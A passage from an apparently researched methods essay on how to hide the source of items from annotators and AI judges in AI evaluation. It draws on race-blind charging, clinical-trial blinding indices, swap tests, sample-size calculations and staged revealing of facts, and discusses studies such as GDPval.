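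The rewrite may also have changed how good the justifications were. Across the original texts, people agreed more with the AI's responses than with the human ones in the most personal dilemmas, but they showed no such preference with the rewritten texts. The evidence that rewriting removed the preference is fairly weak, because the older model's responses hadn't shown a statistically significant advantage on their own. Still, it wouldn't be surprising if cutting an argument to a sentence or two made it less convincing.

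### Race-blind charging

American prosecutors have the most developed system for hiding a fact from people who must still read the text. They decide whether to charge a suspect largely based on a police report, which may reveal the suspect's race in many ways. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, built software to remove those cues and tried it in a large district attorney's office. It masked mentions of race, names, places, and physical details such as hair and eye color. It also masked officers' names, because a prosecutor might remember which neighborhood an officer worked in. The software had to mask "Black male" but not "black car".

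The researchers then tested what a reader could still infer by having an expert read the masked reports and estimate how likely each was to involve a Black person. They scored the estimates by AUC, the chance that a report that involved a Black person got a higher estimate than one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The expert scored 0.70, while a statistical model given only the alleged offenses scored 0.63. Prosecutors have to know the alleged offense, so the researchers considered the masking close to the practical limit.

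California has required a version of this procedure since January 2025. Prosecutors must make a first decision from a redacted file before the ordinary review. *Race-Blind Charging* (Lockwood, 2024), a bulletin for Sacramento police, explains that the law covers only "direct means" of identifying race and exempts some crimes. According to the state's Commission on State Mandates, prosecutors must record any case in which the second review reverses the first decision, and the reason. They must also record why any case couldn't go through the blind review.

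Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested the rule as well as the software. Their program, bc2, uses a language model to redact reports, and California prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In a sample of 1,067 reports from across the country, it missed at least one name, mention of race or relevant physical description in 3.3%. But following the rule perfectly would still leave street names, neighborhoods and hairstyles. The researchers therefore estimated how well a reader could tell reports on non-white suspects from reports on white suspects in the same county:

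| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| The full report | 0.821 |
| What remains after the state's required redactions | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's wider redactions | 0.627 |
| Only basics such as the alleged offense | 0.529 |

The required redactions remove about 40% of the full report's advantage over the basics, and the wider ones remove about two-thirds. These figures assume that the software misses nothing, and they come from a language model's ratings of the clues in each report, combined by a statistical model. An experienced prosecutor might do better or worse. Still, the comparison between the two rules shows that a team can delete everything on its list and leave much of the hidden fact easy to infer.

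Walia and colleagues deliberately left some cues in place, such as a victim's use of African American English, because rewording a victim's statement could change the evidence. They also warn that a blinded prosecutor in a county where most suspects belong to one group may assume that every suspect does, and treat them all more harshly. Annotators could similarly assume that every unattributed reply came from an AI, in which case hiding the source would make their labels more uniform but not fairer.

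It isn't yet clear whether race-blind review makes charging decisions fairer. In the 2021 pilot, charging rates barely changed, but the researchers had found little sign of racial bias in that office beforehand. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024) registered a randomized trial to test the effect on bias. Walia and colleagues report that the trial has finished, but don't give its results.

### When rewriting changes what the annotator judges

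Redaction works fairly well on police reports because a suspect's name usually has nothing to do with whether there is enough evidence to charge. A chatbot's name is equally easy to remove. If a reply includes "As ChatGPT, I can't diagnose you", a team can replace only the name with "[assistant]". Even this change would be a mistake if annotators had to judge whether the chatbot was honest about being an AI.

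Style is harder to remove because it is often part of what annotators judge. In the invented medication case, the chatbot told the woman that it was proud of her for listening to her body. Paraphrasing the reply as "The assistant supports the decision and suggests a mood diary" would hide its gushing tone, which may be what encourages her to stay off her tablets. Shortening a different reply to the same length could remove a warning to call a doctor, and stripping its formatting could make a warning that the user saw in bold easier to miss. A refusal may identify the model that wrote it, but annotators need to see it to judge whether it was justified.

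Some provenance can't be hidden, because the output reveals it. The record lists the test arm as "warm", and an annotator judging whether the reply was too warm will notice that it is warm. The team can still hide which arm it hopes will win.

An edit to hide provenance is safe only if the rubric gives no reason for the label to change. Removing a product name or standardizing the font usually meets this condition, but paraphrasing an entire reply usually doesn't. A team that is unsure can give the original and edited versions to separate groups of annotators and tell both groups the same source. If the labels differ by more than chance, the edit has probably changed something that matters to the judgment, and the team should keep the original wording and accept that it may contain some clues to the source.

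## How can leakage and its effect be measured?

After hiding a source, a team needs to find out whether the items still reveal it, whether annotators guess it correctly, and whether their guesses change the labels. The answers can differ. A classifier may identify the source from punctuation that no annotator notices, and an annotator may correctly suspect that a chatbot wrote a reply but give it the same label as if a nurse had written it.

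### What the masked items reveal

The cheapest way to check for leakage is to train a classifier, rather than ask annotators, to name the source of the team's own masked items, as Sun, Yin and colleagues did with chatbots' replies. Every source should have answered the same prompts, or the classifier may succeed just by recognizing the topic.

The classifier should get everything that appears on the annotator's screen, including dates and item codes. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that fixed codes, such as A for one treatment and B for the other, raise the risk of unblinding, because one slip can reveal the treatment of every patient in the trial. Calling a chatbot "Model A" throughout a project carries the same risk. Once one reply mentions the chatbot's real name, annotators know which chatbot wrote all the other "Model A" replies. Giving each item a new random code avoids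 this.

A classifier that does no better than chance is only mildly reassuring, especially with only a few hundred items, because annotators may recognize clues that the classifier misses, such as a chatbot's catchphrase that was in the news. The check is most useful for comparing two ways of masking the same items before labeling starts.

### Three blinding indices

To find out what annotators infer about an item's source, a team has to ask them. But the share of correct guesses can be misleading. If 80% of items come from an AI, an annotator who always guesses "AI" will be right 80% of the time without having noticed anything. Blinding indices try to correct for this.

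In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) had ten cardiologists review 3,495 ultrasound studies of the heart. Each study came with an initial estimate of how well the heart was pumping, made by either an AI or a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound scans. To make the AI's work harder to recognize, the researchers showed its tracing of the heart's outline for only one beat, although it could have traced every beat. After each review, the cardiologist guessed whether an AI or a sonographer had made the initial estimate.

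| Who made the estimate | Guessed AI | Guessed sonographer | Don't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | 1,740 |
| Sonographer | 418 | 573 | 764 | 1,755 |

The Bang index, from 2004, gives a separate value for each source:

Bang index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers

AI: (557 − 427) / 1,740 = 0.07

Sonographer: (573 − 418) / 1,755 = 0.09

(He and colleagues' text reverses these two values, but their counts support this order.) A value of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, −1 means everyone guessed wrongly, and 0 means right and wrong guesses were equally common. Researchers usually treat anything between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding.

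Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, proposed comparing the two sources directly. Their Simple index leaves out the "don't know" answers and asks how much more often people guess "AI" when it really was the AI:

Simple index = share guessing AI when it was the AI − share guessing AI when it wasn't

557 / 984 − 418 / 991 = 0.57 − 0.42 ≈ 0.14

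An index of 0 means that guesses had nothing to do with the true source. With the same number of guesses for each source, the index equals twice the share of correct guesses, minus 1. The cardiologists were right in 57% of the cases where they guessed.

The conclusion by He and colleagues that the cardiologists couldn't tell the AI's work from the sonographers' is slightly too strong. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give the Simple index a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.19, so the cardiologists probably did a little better than chance. The interval may be too narrow, because only ten people made all the guesses and one of them could have been unusually good at it.

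The Bang index for one group can be high even when nothing has leaked. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalyzed, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that they had, which gives a Bang index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who had sham acupuncture also guessed that theirs was real, which gives an index of −0.81. The two groups guessed almost alike, and the Simple index was only 0.10. Annotators who assume that every reply comes from a chatbot would produce the same pattern. A team that calculated the Bang index for the chatbot's replies alone would wrongly conclude that its masking had failed.

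### Why the James index reads 0.68

The James index, from 1996, is the oldest of the three and uses a different scale. It runs from 0, when everyone guesses correctly, to 1, when everyone answers "don't know". Researchers usually count anything above 0.5 as acceptable blinding. The cardiologists' James index is 0.68, which indicates good blinding, although the same value on the Bang index would indicate very poor blinding.

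With two sources, the formula reduces to:

James index = [1 + D + (1 − D) × (W / W₀ − 1)] / 2

D is the share of all answers that were "don't know". W is the share of guesses that were wrong, and W₀ is the share that would have been wrong if guesses were unrelated to the source. The full formula also weights different kinds of answer, but the weight for wrong guesses cancels out here. The cardiologists answered "don't know" 1,520 times out of 3,495, so D is 0.435. Of their 1,975 guesses, 845 were wrong, so W is 0.428. W₀ is almost exactly 0.5.

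James index = [1 + 0.435 + 0.565 × (0.428 / 0.5 − 1)] / 2 ≈ 0.68

Most of this value's distance from 0.5 comes from the "don't know" answers. If the cardiologists had always guessed and been right at the same rate, their ability to recognize the AI's work would have been the same, but D would be 0 and the index would be 0.43, which most researchers would read as a failure.

### What does "don't know" mean?

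The James index counts "don't know" as the best possible answer. Petroff and colleagues object that the number of people who give this answer depends heavily on how the question is asked. In their own trial, which compared a heart procedure with a sham, 29% of patients at one hospital answered "don't know" and 72% did at another. Nothing suggests that the second hospital hid the treatment better. They also point out that the James index is 0.5 both when everyone guesses at random, which is excellent blinding, and when half the people know the answer and the other half say "don't know", which is very poor blinding.

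They would therefore drop the "don't know" option and have people with no idea pick an answer at random. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, who include one of the inventors of the Bang index, reply that this would hide genuine uncertainty and that some people may refuse to answer. Leaving out the "don't know" answers afterwards can also produce absurd results. If 15 out of 100 people in each group guess correctly and the other 85 say "don't know", the Simple index is 1, as if everyone had known. Counting each "don't know" as half a guess for each source, which Petroff and colleagues recommend for data like this, gives an index of 0.15. The same adjustment lowers the cardiologists' index from 0.14 to 0.08, which is the average of their two Bang values.

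People who answer "don't know" may still have a suspicion, which researchers can test by asking them to guess. In a surgical trial described in *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, making the undecided patients guess changed the Bang index from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. That study had only 26 participants, so a few people account for the whole change. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues' data include a much larger trial, of cholesterol drugs, in which researchers also pressed undecided patients to guess. The drug was the guess of 48% of those taking it and 44% of those on the placebo, so these patients really didn't know which they were taking.

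An annotation team can avoid most of the problem by requiring annotators to guess where the case came from and then asking how confident they are. The team can then compute a Simple index for every annotator, and the confidence ratings record how unsure they were.

### When to ask

In medicine, Petroff and colleagues recommend asking patients to guess their treatment soon after they receive it, before they can feel whether it has worked. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this timing matters. The 278 participants were trying to conceive and had received either a minor procedure on the womb or a sham. The researchers randomly assigned them to guess their treatment either early or after three months, when they knew whether they were pregnant.

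The overall James index was almost the same for early guesses (0.41) and late guesses (0.43). But the late guesses partly tracked whether the woman had become pregnant. Among women who had the real procedure, all nine who became pregnant guessed that they had received it, compared with 29 of the 57 who didn't become pregnant. The sham group showed a similar pattern, although the trials found no evidence that the procedure affected pregnancy. An index can therefore stay about the same even when the reasons for the guesses change.

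Annotators have no equivalent of the early guess, because they meet the clues to the source and the quality of the reply in the same text. The team can at least keep the guess from influencing the label by asking for it only once the label is final. This doesn't protect later items, because an annotator who expects the question will start looking for clues. The cardiologists in He et al. answered it after every study and may have become more suspicious as a result.

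A safer plan is to ask only a randomly chosen group of annotators. If their labels differ from the others', the question has affected their work. The team could also run the whole test on a pilot batch, as the CONSORT guidance suggests for trials.

Asking annotators how they know a case's source also helps. In a trial of training for people with spinal cord injuries, the assessors first said whether anything had revealed the patient's treatment, and guessed only if nothing had. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* mentions careless remarks and a practice sheet left near a bed as possible giveaways. A team can fix leaks like these, but it may be unable to remove a chatbot's recognizable style. The trial's staff also surveyed the assessors' expectations, and 14 of the 18 who replied predicted that the training would work, so any leak would probably have favored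 the training.

### The case against asking at all

Some trialists think testing whether blinding worked does more harm than good. David Sackett, a pioneer of evidence-based medicine, called it a "mug's game". His example was a trial of aspirin and another drug, sulfinpyrazone, for preventing strokes. The doctors expected sulfinpyrazone to work better, so they guessed that the patients who did well had taken it. Aspirin actually worked better, so their guesses reflected their hunches about the drugs rather than a leak.

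CONSORT, the reporting standard for trials, used to ask researchers how they had assessed the success of blinding. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010), in *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, removed this request because no empirical evidence supported the practice and there were theoretical doubts about the validity of such tests. The 2025 version doesn't bring it back. It points out that people questioned at the end of a trial often know how the patient did, so a correct guess about which treatment the patient received may only mean that the treatment worked. But it encourages researchers who do test blinding to report the results in full.

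Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, think the standard dropped tests of blinding too readily. Even mistaken hunches can bias a trial if they differ between the groups, as the hunches of Sackett's doctors may have. They also cite a trial in which vitamin C seemed to help against colds. Some patients had recognized the pills by their taste, and among those who hadn't, vitamin C made no difference. Webster and colleagues suggest asking people why they guessed as they did. A patient who says "my mouth is dry" has noticed a side effect, which is a failure of blinding, while one who says "I feel better" may only have noticed that the drug works.

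Sackett's objection applies to annotation too. Suppose one of two chatbots gives more dangerous advice, and annotators know its reputation. They will attribute the dangerous replies to it and often be right, even if the masking is perfect. The index will be above zero because the chatbots differ in what the annotators are judging. It helps to ask annotators for the reasons behind their guesses, and the team can calculate the index only for replies that received the same label. If annotators can still tell the chatbots apart among replies they all marked "acceptable", something other than obvious danger is probably revealing the source.

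The objection is a good reason not to judge the study by an index alone, but a weaker reason not to collect the guesses. Collecting them takes little effort and may reveal a leak that the team can fix, although no index can show whether the labels changed.

### The full swap test

To measure that, the team has to control what annotators believe about the source. The full version of the swap test crosses the true source with a randomly assigned stated source and adds a group that sees no source. The figures below are invented and show the share of replies annotators marked "harmful".

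| True source | No source stated | "Written by a chatbot" | "Written by a nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 32% | 34% | 28% |
| Nurse | 24% | 27% | 21% |

Let L(t, s) be the average label for items that really came from t when the stated source is s. The effect of the stated source on those items is then:

L(t, chatbot) − L(t, nurse)

The effect of the attribution is 34 − 28 = 6 percentage points for the chatbot's replies and 27 − 21 = 6 for the nurses'. If the effect had been 10 points for one source's replies and 2 for the other's, the average would still be 6, even though the attribution mattered more for one source's replies.

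Each column compares the replies themselves, with the stated source held constant. The chatbot's replies are 7 points worse in both columns that state a source. If every reply were attributed to its true source, the gap would be 34 − 21 = 13 points, nearly twice as large. When no source is stated, the gap is 8 points. Leakage could explain the extra point if annotators were slightly more likely to suspect a chatbot when one had written the reply.

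No annotator should see the same reply twice, since that would reveal the purpose of the test, but an AI judge can label all six versions. The team should also check whether annotators believed the attributions, since they won't believe that a nurse wrote a reply that begins "As an AI". If attributing replies to a chatbot instead of a nurse raises the share of annotators who believe a chatbot wrote them by only 80 percentage points, a measured effect of 6 points implies that the belief itself has an effect of about 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 points, assuming that the attribution works only by changing who annotators think wrote the reply.

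Half of the attributions are false, so the team should tell the annotators afterwards and keep those labels out of its ordinary data. The same design works for other fields. For instance, the team would test the effect of an automatic flag by assigning the flag at random.

### Leakage times belief

A team usually wants to know how much leakage distorts a blinded comparison. It can estimate this by combining the two measurements. Let b be the amount that believing "a chatbot wrote this" adds to a label. Let c be the share of the chatbot's replies that annotators attribute to a chatbot, and n the share of the nurses' replies that they attribute to one. Let Q be the average label that each set of replies would get if annotators believed that nurses had written all of it. The blinded averages are then:

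chatbot's replies: Q(chatbot) + b × c

nurses' replies: Q(nurse) + b × n

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

gap between the averages = Q(chatbot) − Q(nurse) + b × (c − n)

The first two terms are the comparison the team wanted, and the last is the bias. Since c − n is the Simple index for annotators who all made a guess:

bias ≈ leakage × effect of belief

In the invented table, leakage would be 0.17 if annotators attributed two-thirds of the chatbot's replies and half of the nurses' replies to a chatbot. Multiplying this by the 6-point effect gives the extra point in the blinded column.

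The simulated trials in *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios* (Bang, 2016) can be used to check this formula. In one set, the Bang index was 0.4 in both groups. Patients who believed they had the treatment overstated their result by 0.2 on average, those who believed they had the control understated it by 0.2, and the undecided did neither. Believing they had the treatment rather than the control therefore raised patients' reported results by 0.4, so the formula predicts a bias of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is what the simulation produced. When patients in both groups leaned towards guessing "treatment" to the same degree, the bias was zero.

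The approximation depends on several assumptions:

- Belief has the same effect on both sources' items, good and bad alike. When Bang made the distortion grow with the patient's true result, the bias reached 0.07 in some trials with no leakage at all, compared with a true treatment effect of 0.3.
- The guess reflects what the annotator believed while labeling. If the label came first and suggested the guess, the index overstates the leakage that matters.
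- A private suspicion affects labels as much as an explicit attribution does. It probably affects them less, in which case the formula overstates the bias.
- The annotators who guess correctly aren't also the ones who react most strongly to the source.

The cardiologists' leakage of 0.14 gives a sense of scale, as does the effect in Festor and colleagues' second experiment, where readers rated advice 0.31 points lower on a five-point scale when told an AI had written it.

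0.14 × 0.31 ≈ 0.04 points

The result is only an illustration because the studies are unrelated. One had cardiologists judge heart scans, and the other had the public judge relationship advice. The result also covers only the cases where the cardiologists guessed. Counting the "don't know" answers as halfway between the two beliefs lowers the leakage to 0.08 and the bias to about 0.03 points. Showing everyone the true source would produce a bias of 0.31 points, so even leaky blinding would remove most of it. If annotators identified the source 71% of the time, as Garcia and colleagues' participants did with the newer model, the leakage would be 0.42 and the bias 0.13 points.

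The formula also shows why a fixed cutoff for an index is a poor guide. An index of 0.2 can be harmless or serious, depending on how much annotators care about the source. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* criticizes trialists for first declaring a trial blinded or not and then separately estimating how well the treatment worked. A small change in a few people's answers can reverse the verdict on blinding.

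A team can also use the formula backwards, to calculate how strong a bias would have to be to explain a result. In He and colleagues' study, cardiologists changed the AI's estimates by 2.79 points on average and the sonographers' by 3.77. With a leakage of 0.08, cardiologists' beliefs about the source would have to change the size of a correction by about 12 points to account for that gap, which is several times the size of the corrections. The corrections also didn't depend on the guesses in any consistent way. Cardiologists changed the AI's estimates slightly more when they thought an AI had made them (3.64 points against 3.38), but changed the sonographers' slightly less (3.82 against 4.00). Leakage therefore almost certainly doesn't explain the AI's advantage.

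### Can a team correct the labels afterwards?

Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023), in *The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'*, developed a way to estimate a trial's result under perfect blinding. They sort the results by the treatment patients received and the one they guessed they had received, then resample them so that half of the guesses are correct. In simulated trials with a useless drug and 70% correct guesses, patients' expectations alone created an apparent benefit of 2.91 points, and 78% of the trials showed a false significant effect, compared with 3% after the correction.

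They also reanalyzed a trial of very small doses of psychedelic drugs, in which participants correctly guessed their treatment 72% of the time. The drugs had seemed to improve mood, energy and creativity and reduce depression. After the correction, only the effect on energy was still significant, and it was about 40% smaller.

The simulations are convincing for the situation they describe, where side effects reveal the treatment and that belief then changes the score. But in the real trial, people may have felt energetic because of the drug and guessed correctly for that reason, in which case the correction would remove some of a real effect. Annotation carries the same risk when a harmful reply makes annotators suspect a chatbot. A corrected comparison is worth reporting beside the original, not in place of it, to show how much the conclusion depends on the guesses.

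### How many labels does a swap test need?

A swap test with too few labels will probably find nothing, whether or not there is a bias. Suppose annotators mark 30% of replies harmful under one stated source, and the team wants to detect a shift of 5 percentage points under another. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. If p is the base rate and d the shift, the usual approximation is:

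labels per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

= 7.84 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 1,320

The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula assumes that labels in both groups vary as much as they do at 30%. Allowing for the slightly greater variation at 35% raises the number to about 1,370.

Halving the shift to be detected quadruples the number of labels needed. Detecting a shift of 1 point would take about 33,000 labels per group. Measuring the extra point in the invented table directly, by comparing the gap in the blinded column with the gaps in the other two, would take more than 40,000 labels in each of the six cells. Multiplying leakage by the effect of belief requires much less data, which is the main reason to accept its assumptions. About 200 guesses per source would be enough to detect a leakage of 0.14.

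Small samples can also make blinding look better than it was. In a study that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalyzed, soloists tried to tell new violins from old Italian ones. The Simple index was 0.04, but with only 69 answers, its confidence interval ran from −0.20 to 0.26. The soloists may have been just guessing, or may have done better than the cardiologists.

All these numbers assume independent labels, and labels from the same annotator aren't independent, because some people are stricter than others. If each annotator works under only one stated source, the team should multiply the number of labels by:

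1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of labels per annotator and r is the correlation between labels from the same annotator. With 40 labels each and a correlation of just 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95, so the number of labels needed per group rises from 1,320 to about 3,900. Hiring more annotators to label fewer items each lowers this number. Labels for the same reply are also correlated, since most people will call an obviously dangerous reply harmful, so 1,320 labels of 50 replies would provide much less information than one label for each of 1,320 replies.

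A team can reduce the problem by showing each reply under every stated source, with different annotators seeing each version, and by giving every annotator a mix of sources. Differences between replies and in how strict annotators are then largely cancel out. But annotators who see the stated source change from one reply to the next may realize what the team is testing. Annotators may also differ in how much the source sways them, so a test with five annotators shows only how those five react, even if each produces many labels.

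## What should annotators see, and in what order?

Few teams can run a swap test for every field in an item's record, but they can decide in advance when to show annotators each fact, as forensic laboratories do with sequential unmasking. Researchers have used most of the steps in AI evaluation, though nobody seems to have compared the full sequence with ordinary annotation.

### Deciding what to show

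The team starts by writing down the question and the rule for answering it. For the invented medication case, the question might be "Given what this chatbot could see, was its reply harmful, borderline or acceptable?" The rubric might keep the earlier rule that encouraging someone to stay off a medicine is harmful if the chatbot could see an illness that makes stopping dangerous. The reply would be borderline if the chatbot couldn't see such an illness but encouraged the person to stay off the medicine without asking what it was for.

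A coordinator who won't label any items then goes through the record and decides whether to show each field from the start, delay it until annotators have recorded a first label, or withhold it entirely. If the rubric makes a field relevant, annotators need it before they give a final label, so the coordinator can delay it but not withhold it. Delaying makes sense when a fact could change how annotators read the whole reply. For example, an annotator who learns about the epilepsy first may find even the mood diary reckless.

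| Field | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human or AI author | Shown as "an AI assistant" on every item | The question is about a chatbot |
| 2. Model and developer | Withheld | The rubric treats all developers alike |
| 3. User's name, sex and age | "Adult" shown, the rest withheld | The rubric is stricter for minors |
| 4. Epilepsy, from earlier chats the chatbot could see | Delayed | Relevant, but likely to color the whole reply |
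| 5. How the team collected it | Withheld | The rubric gives it no role |
| 6. Automatic flag | Withheld | It is another opinion about the same reply |
| 7. First annotator's label | Withheld | It is another opinion about the same reply |
| 8. Wellness app, encouraging tone | Shown | The rubric allows a warm tone if the operator asked for one |
| 9. Hospital admission | Withheld | The chatbot couldn't have known |
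| 10. Test arm | Withheld | The rubric gives it no role |

### Building the masked view

The coordinator next makes a separate file that holds only what annotators may see. Davide and Collovà (2026) did this in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, which tested whether altering a language model's internal activity made it correct its factual errors. Their outside annotator worked from a form that left out the name of the experimental arm and the verdict of an automatic check, so that "the blinding is a property of the file and not of an instruction". *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) similarly withheld every file that held an automatic detector's verdicts, because sending even one would have broken the blinding.

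Telling a judge to ignore clues about a source is a weaker protection than removing them. The AI judge in *WorkFactory* (2026) compares two submissions without their authors' names and is told, "Never infer model identity from style, filenames, metadata, or self-description". A team that renames the files and deletes the metadata doesn't need to mention either in the instruction. The prompt also forbids the judge to include a guessed identity in its answer, so the team loses an easy way to find out that identifying information has leaked.

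In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) hid an AI system's grades from a doctor and used a program to confirm that nothing on the screen varied with the grade. Another team could do this by changing a withheld field in the record, rebuilding the masked file and comparing the two versions byte by byte. Any difference is a leak, perhaps through a file name or the order of the items. The check can't find clues in the reply itself.

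Annotators can still guess the outcome of a case if they know it came from an incident queue. Mixing in ordinary conversations fixes this, but it means labeling items that nobody needed to review.

### Two labels from each annotator

The annotator reads the masked exchange, chooses a label, rates their confidence from 1 to 5 and names any missing fact that could change the answer. They also need a "can't tell" option, because the masked view may leave out too much. In Fox and colleagues' study, a doctor judged whether AI-written medical notes had left out something important. The doctor saw only an excerpt for eight of the ten notes, and gave no verdict on two of those eight. In one comment, the doctor asked to see more of the note.

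The software then locks the first label and reveals the epilepsy. The annotator keeps or changes the label and gives a reason, such as a rule that now applies, a detail they had overlooked or a change of mind. A second annotator goes through the same steps without seeing any of the first one's answers. These labels are invented:

| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| First label | Borderline | Acceptable |
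| Confidence | 3 | 2 |
| Missing fact | What the tablets were for | What the tablets were for |
| Label after the epilepsy is revealed | Harmful | Borderline |
| Confidence | 5 | 4 |
| Reason | The chatbot could see the illness and still encouraged her | The chatbot should have asked about the tablets, but praise isn't encouragement to stay off them |

The annotators disagree by one step both times, but the cause changes. At first, both are guessing about the illness. Once they know about it, they disagree over whether "proud of you" counts as encouragement, and more facts about the user won't settle that. An adjudicator who sees the same fields and both reasons, but not who gave them, might decide that praise does count and label the reply harmful. The team should then add that rule to the rubric and recheck similar replies.

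An AI judge can follow the same steps if the team puts the delayed facts in a separate, later prompt. Those facts should have their own field rather than being folded into a summary. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, gave language models sets of web pages that all repeated one unreliable source. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognized the problem in 97 of 100 cases. When the next step received only GPT-4o's summary, 76 of 100 answers still treated the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary reduced that number to three.

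### Which label to use

The revised label is the annotators' answer to the question the team wrote, so it is the one to use for a verdict on the reply. It also suits comparisons between two chatbots, provided their names are still hidden. The first label is useful for checking an AI judge that saw only the exchange, because the annotators had the same information when they gave it. It is a poor substitute for a verdict on the text alone, because the annotators were trying to judge the chatbot's conduct with a fact missing. A team that wants to know whether the words are harmful in general should ask them that question.

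If the team reveals something that the rubric treats as irrelevant, such as the hospital admission, the first label should normally stand. An annotator who then wants a harsher label may just be judging in hindsight. The label can change if the annotator points to something in the exchange that they had missed and that supports the new label.

Some labels would change on a second reading anyway, so the team can give a random half of the items a second look with nothing new. Suppose it does this with 400 replies (the figures are invented):

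| Second look | Harmful at first | Changed to harmful | Changed from harmful | Harmful afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness revealed (200 replies) | 40 | 36 | 6 | 70 |
| Nothing new (200 replies) | 40 | 9 | 3 | 46 |

The share of replies marked harmful rose by 15 percentage points when annotators learned about the illness and by 3 points when they learned nothing new, so the illness accounts for about 12 points. Annotators should afterwards be told about the illness for the "nothing new" half too, because those replies still need a final label.

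People may also defend a label because they have already committed to it. A small extra group that gets every relevant fact at the start can show whether this happens. If that group's labels are harsher than the revised labels, the annotators who revised are probably sticking too closely to their first answers.

Fox and colleagues reported a doctor's labels from before and after the doctor saw an AI system's reasoning, and the results depended heavily on which set was used. The doctor, a co-author of the paper, first graded how serious it would be to leave each of 24 facts out of a medical note, without seeing the system's grades. The doctor's grades matched the system's on nine facts. The doctor then saw the system's grade and reasoning for the other 15, changed five grades and kept ten. The system had flagged ten of the 24 facts as critical omissions. The doctor rated one of those ten critical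 at first, and six after seeing the system's reasoning.

It is hard to know how much of that change was an improvement. Fox and colleagues reopened only the disagreements, so agreement with the system could only rise. They attribute the five changes to medical context that the doctor hadn't weighed in a fast blind pass, but the full transcript had been on the screen from the start. The doctor had spent under eight minutes on all 24 items, or about 20 seconds each, and might have caught the same points in a slower blind pass, with no risk of deferring to the system. A team that reopens disagreements should therefore also reopen a random sample of agreements. Fox and colleagues did report the blind result first, with the revised one beside it, so readers can judge for themselves.

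### What recent studies hide

AI researchers now often hide several fields from annotators at once. The annotators who rechecked labels for *They Are Not the Same* (2026) saw no source, proposed or final labels and no provenance, and didn't know which part of the sample an item came from. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two graduate students rated the work of "Agent A" and "Agent B", names that weren't tied to particular models.

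Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, used an AI judge to grade answers to business-school cases against automatically written rubrics. To check the judge, three trained annotators each wrote their own rubric and graded the answers before seeing the automated rubrics or grades. An annotator who had read the automated rubric first might have agreed with the judge's grades only because the rubric had influenced what they looked for.

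Annotators can be blinded to a case's source even when the label is openly a matter of taste. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without seeing which paper or year each came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying and about one in ten of the 2026 uses, although they seldom agreed on which. To measure drift, the researchers also included 40 hidden repeats per annotator in each batch.

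Both annotators had expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more. The paper acknowledges that this expectation may have made them notice the phrase more in general, but argues that they couldn't apply it to individual items. That seems slightly too confident, because they saw the sentences before and after each use, and a mention of a recent chatbot would have given away the year.

Davide and Collovà's form had a similar limit. Annotators judged whether each new answer improved on the model's original one. The main treatment changed 22 of 25 answers and the control treatment only seven, so anyone who assumed that a changed answer came from the main treatment would have been right 22 times out of 29. A few biased labels could not explain a result of eleven corrections against none, but the same clue could matter if the results were closer.

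### How GDPval blinds its graders

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare AI models' work with a human expert's on 220 tasks, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet. The graders saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work.

The researchers removed models' names from the file names but left the style and content alone. They acknowledge in a footnote that graders may still have been able to tell which model each file came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

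The researchers reasonably left the style alone, since it was part of what graders judged, but they could have replaced the word "Grok". More importantly, the paper's account of the grading doesn't mention asking graders which work they thought was human, so readers can't tell how often graders knew which was which. It also doesn't say whether graders knew that OpenAI, whose own models were competing, was running the study. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, beat or tied with the human expert 47.6% of the time, which is close enough to half that a modest bias for or against AI could have changed which side it fell on.

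OpenAI could still investigate this with little effort. The graders wrote detailed reasons for their choices, and searching these for phrases such as "the AI version" would give a rough minimum for how often the graders suspected a source.

Later studies have replaced the experts with AI judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) sends the judge cleaned-up content and balances which candidate comes first. Its judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons for one model. Cleaning up the content is better than telling the judge to ignore clues about the source, but the judge can still favor its own outputs.

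### Time, staff and lost context

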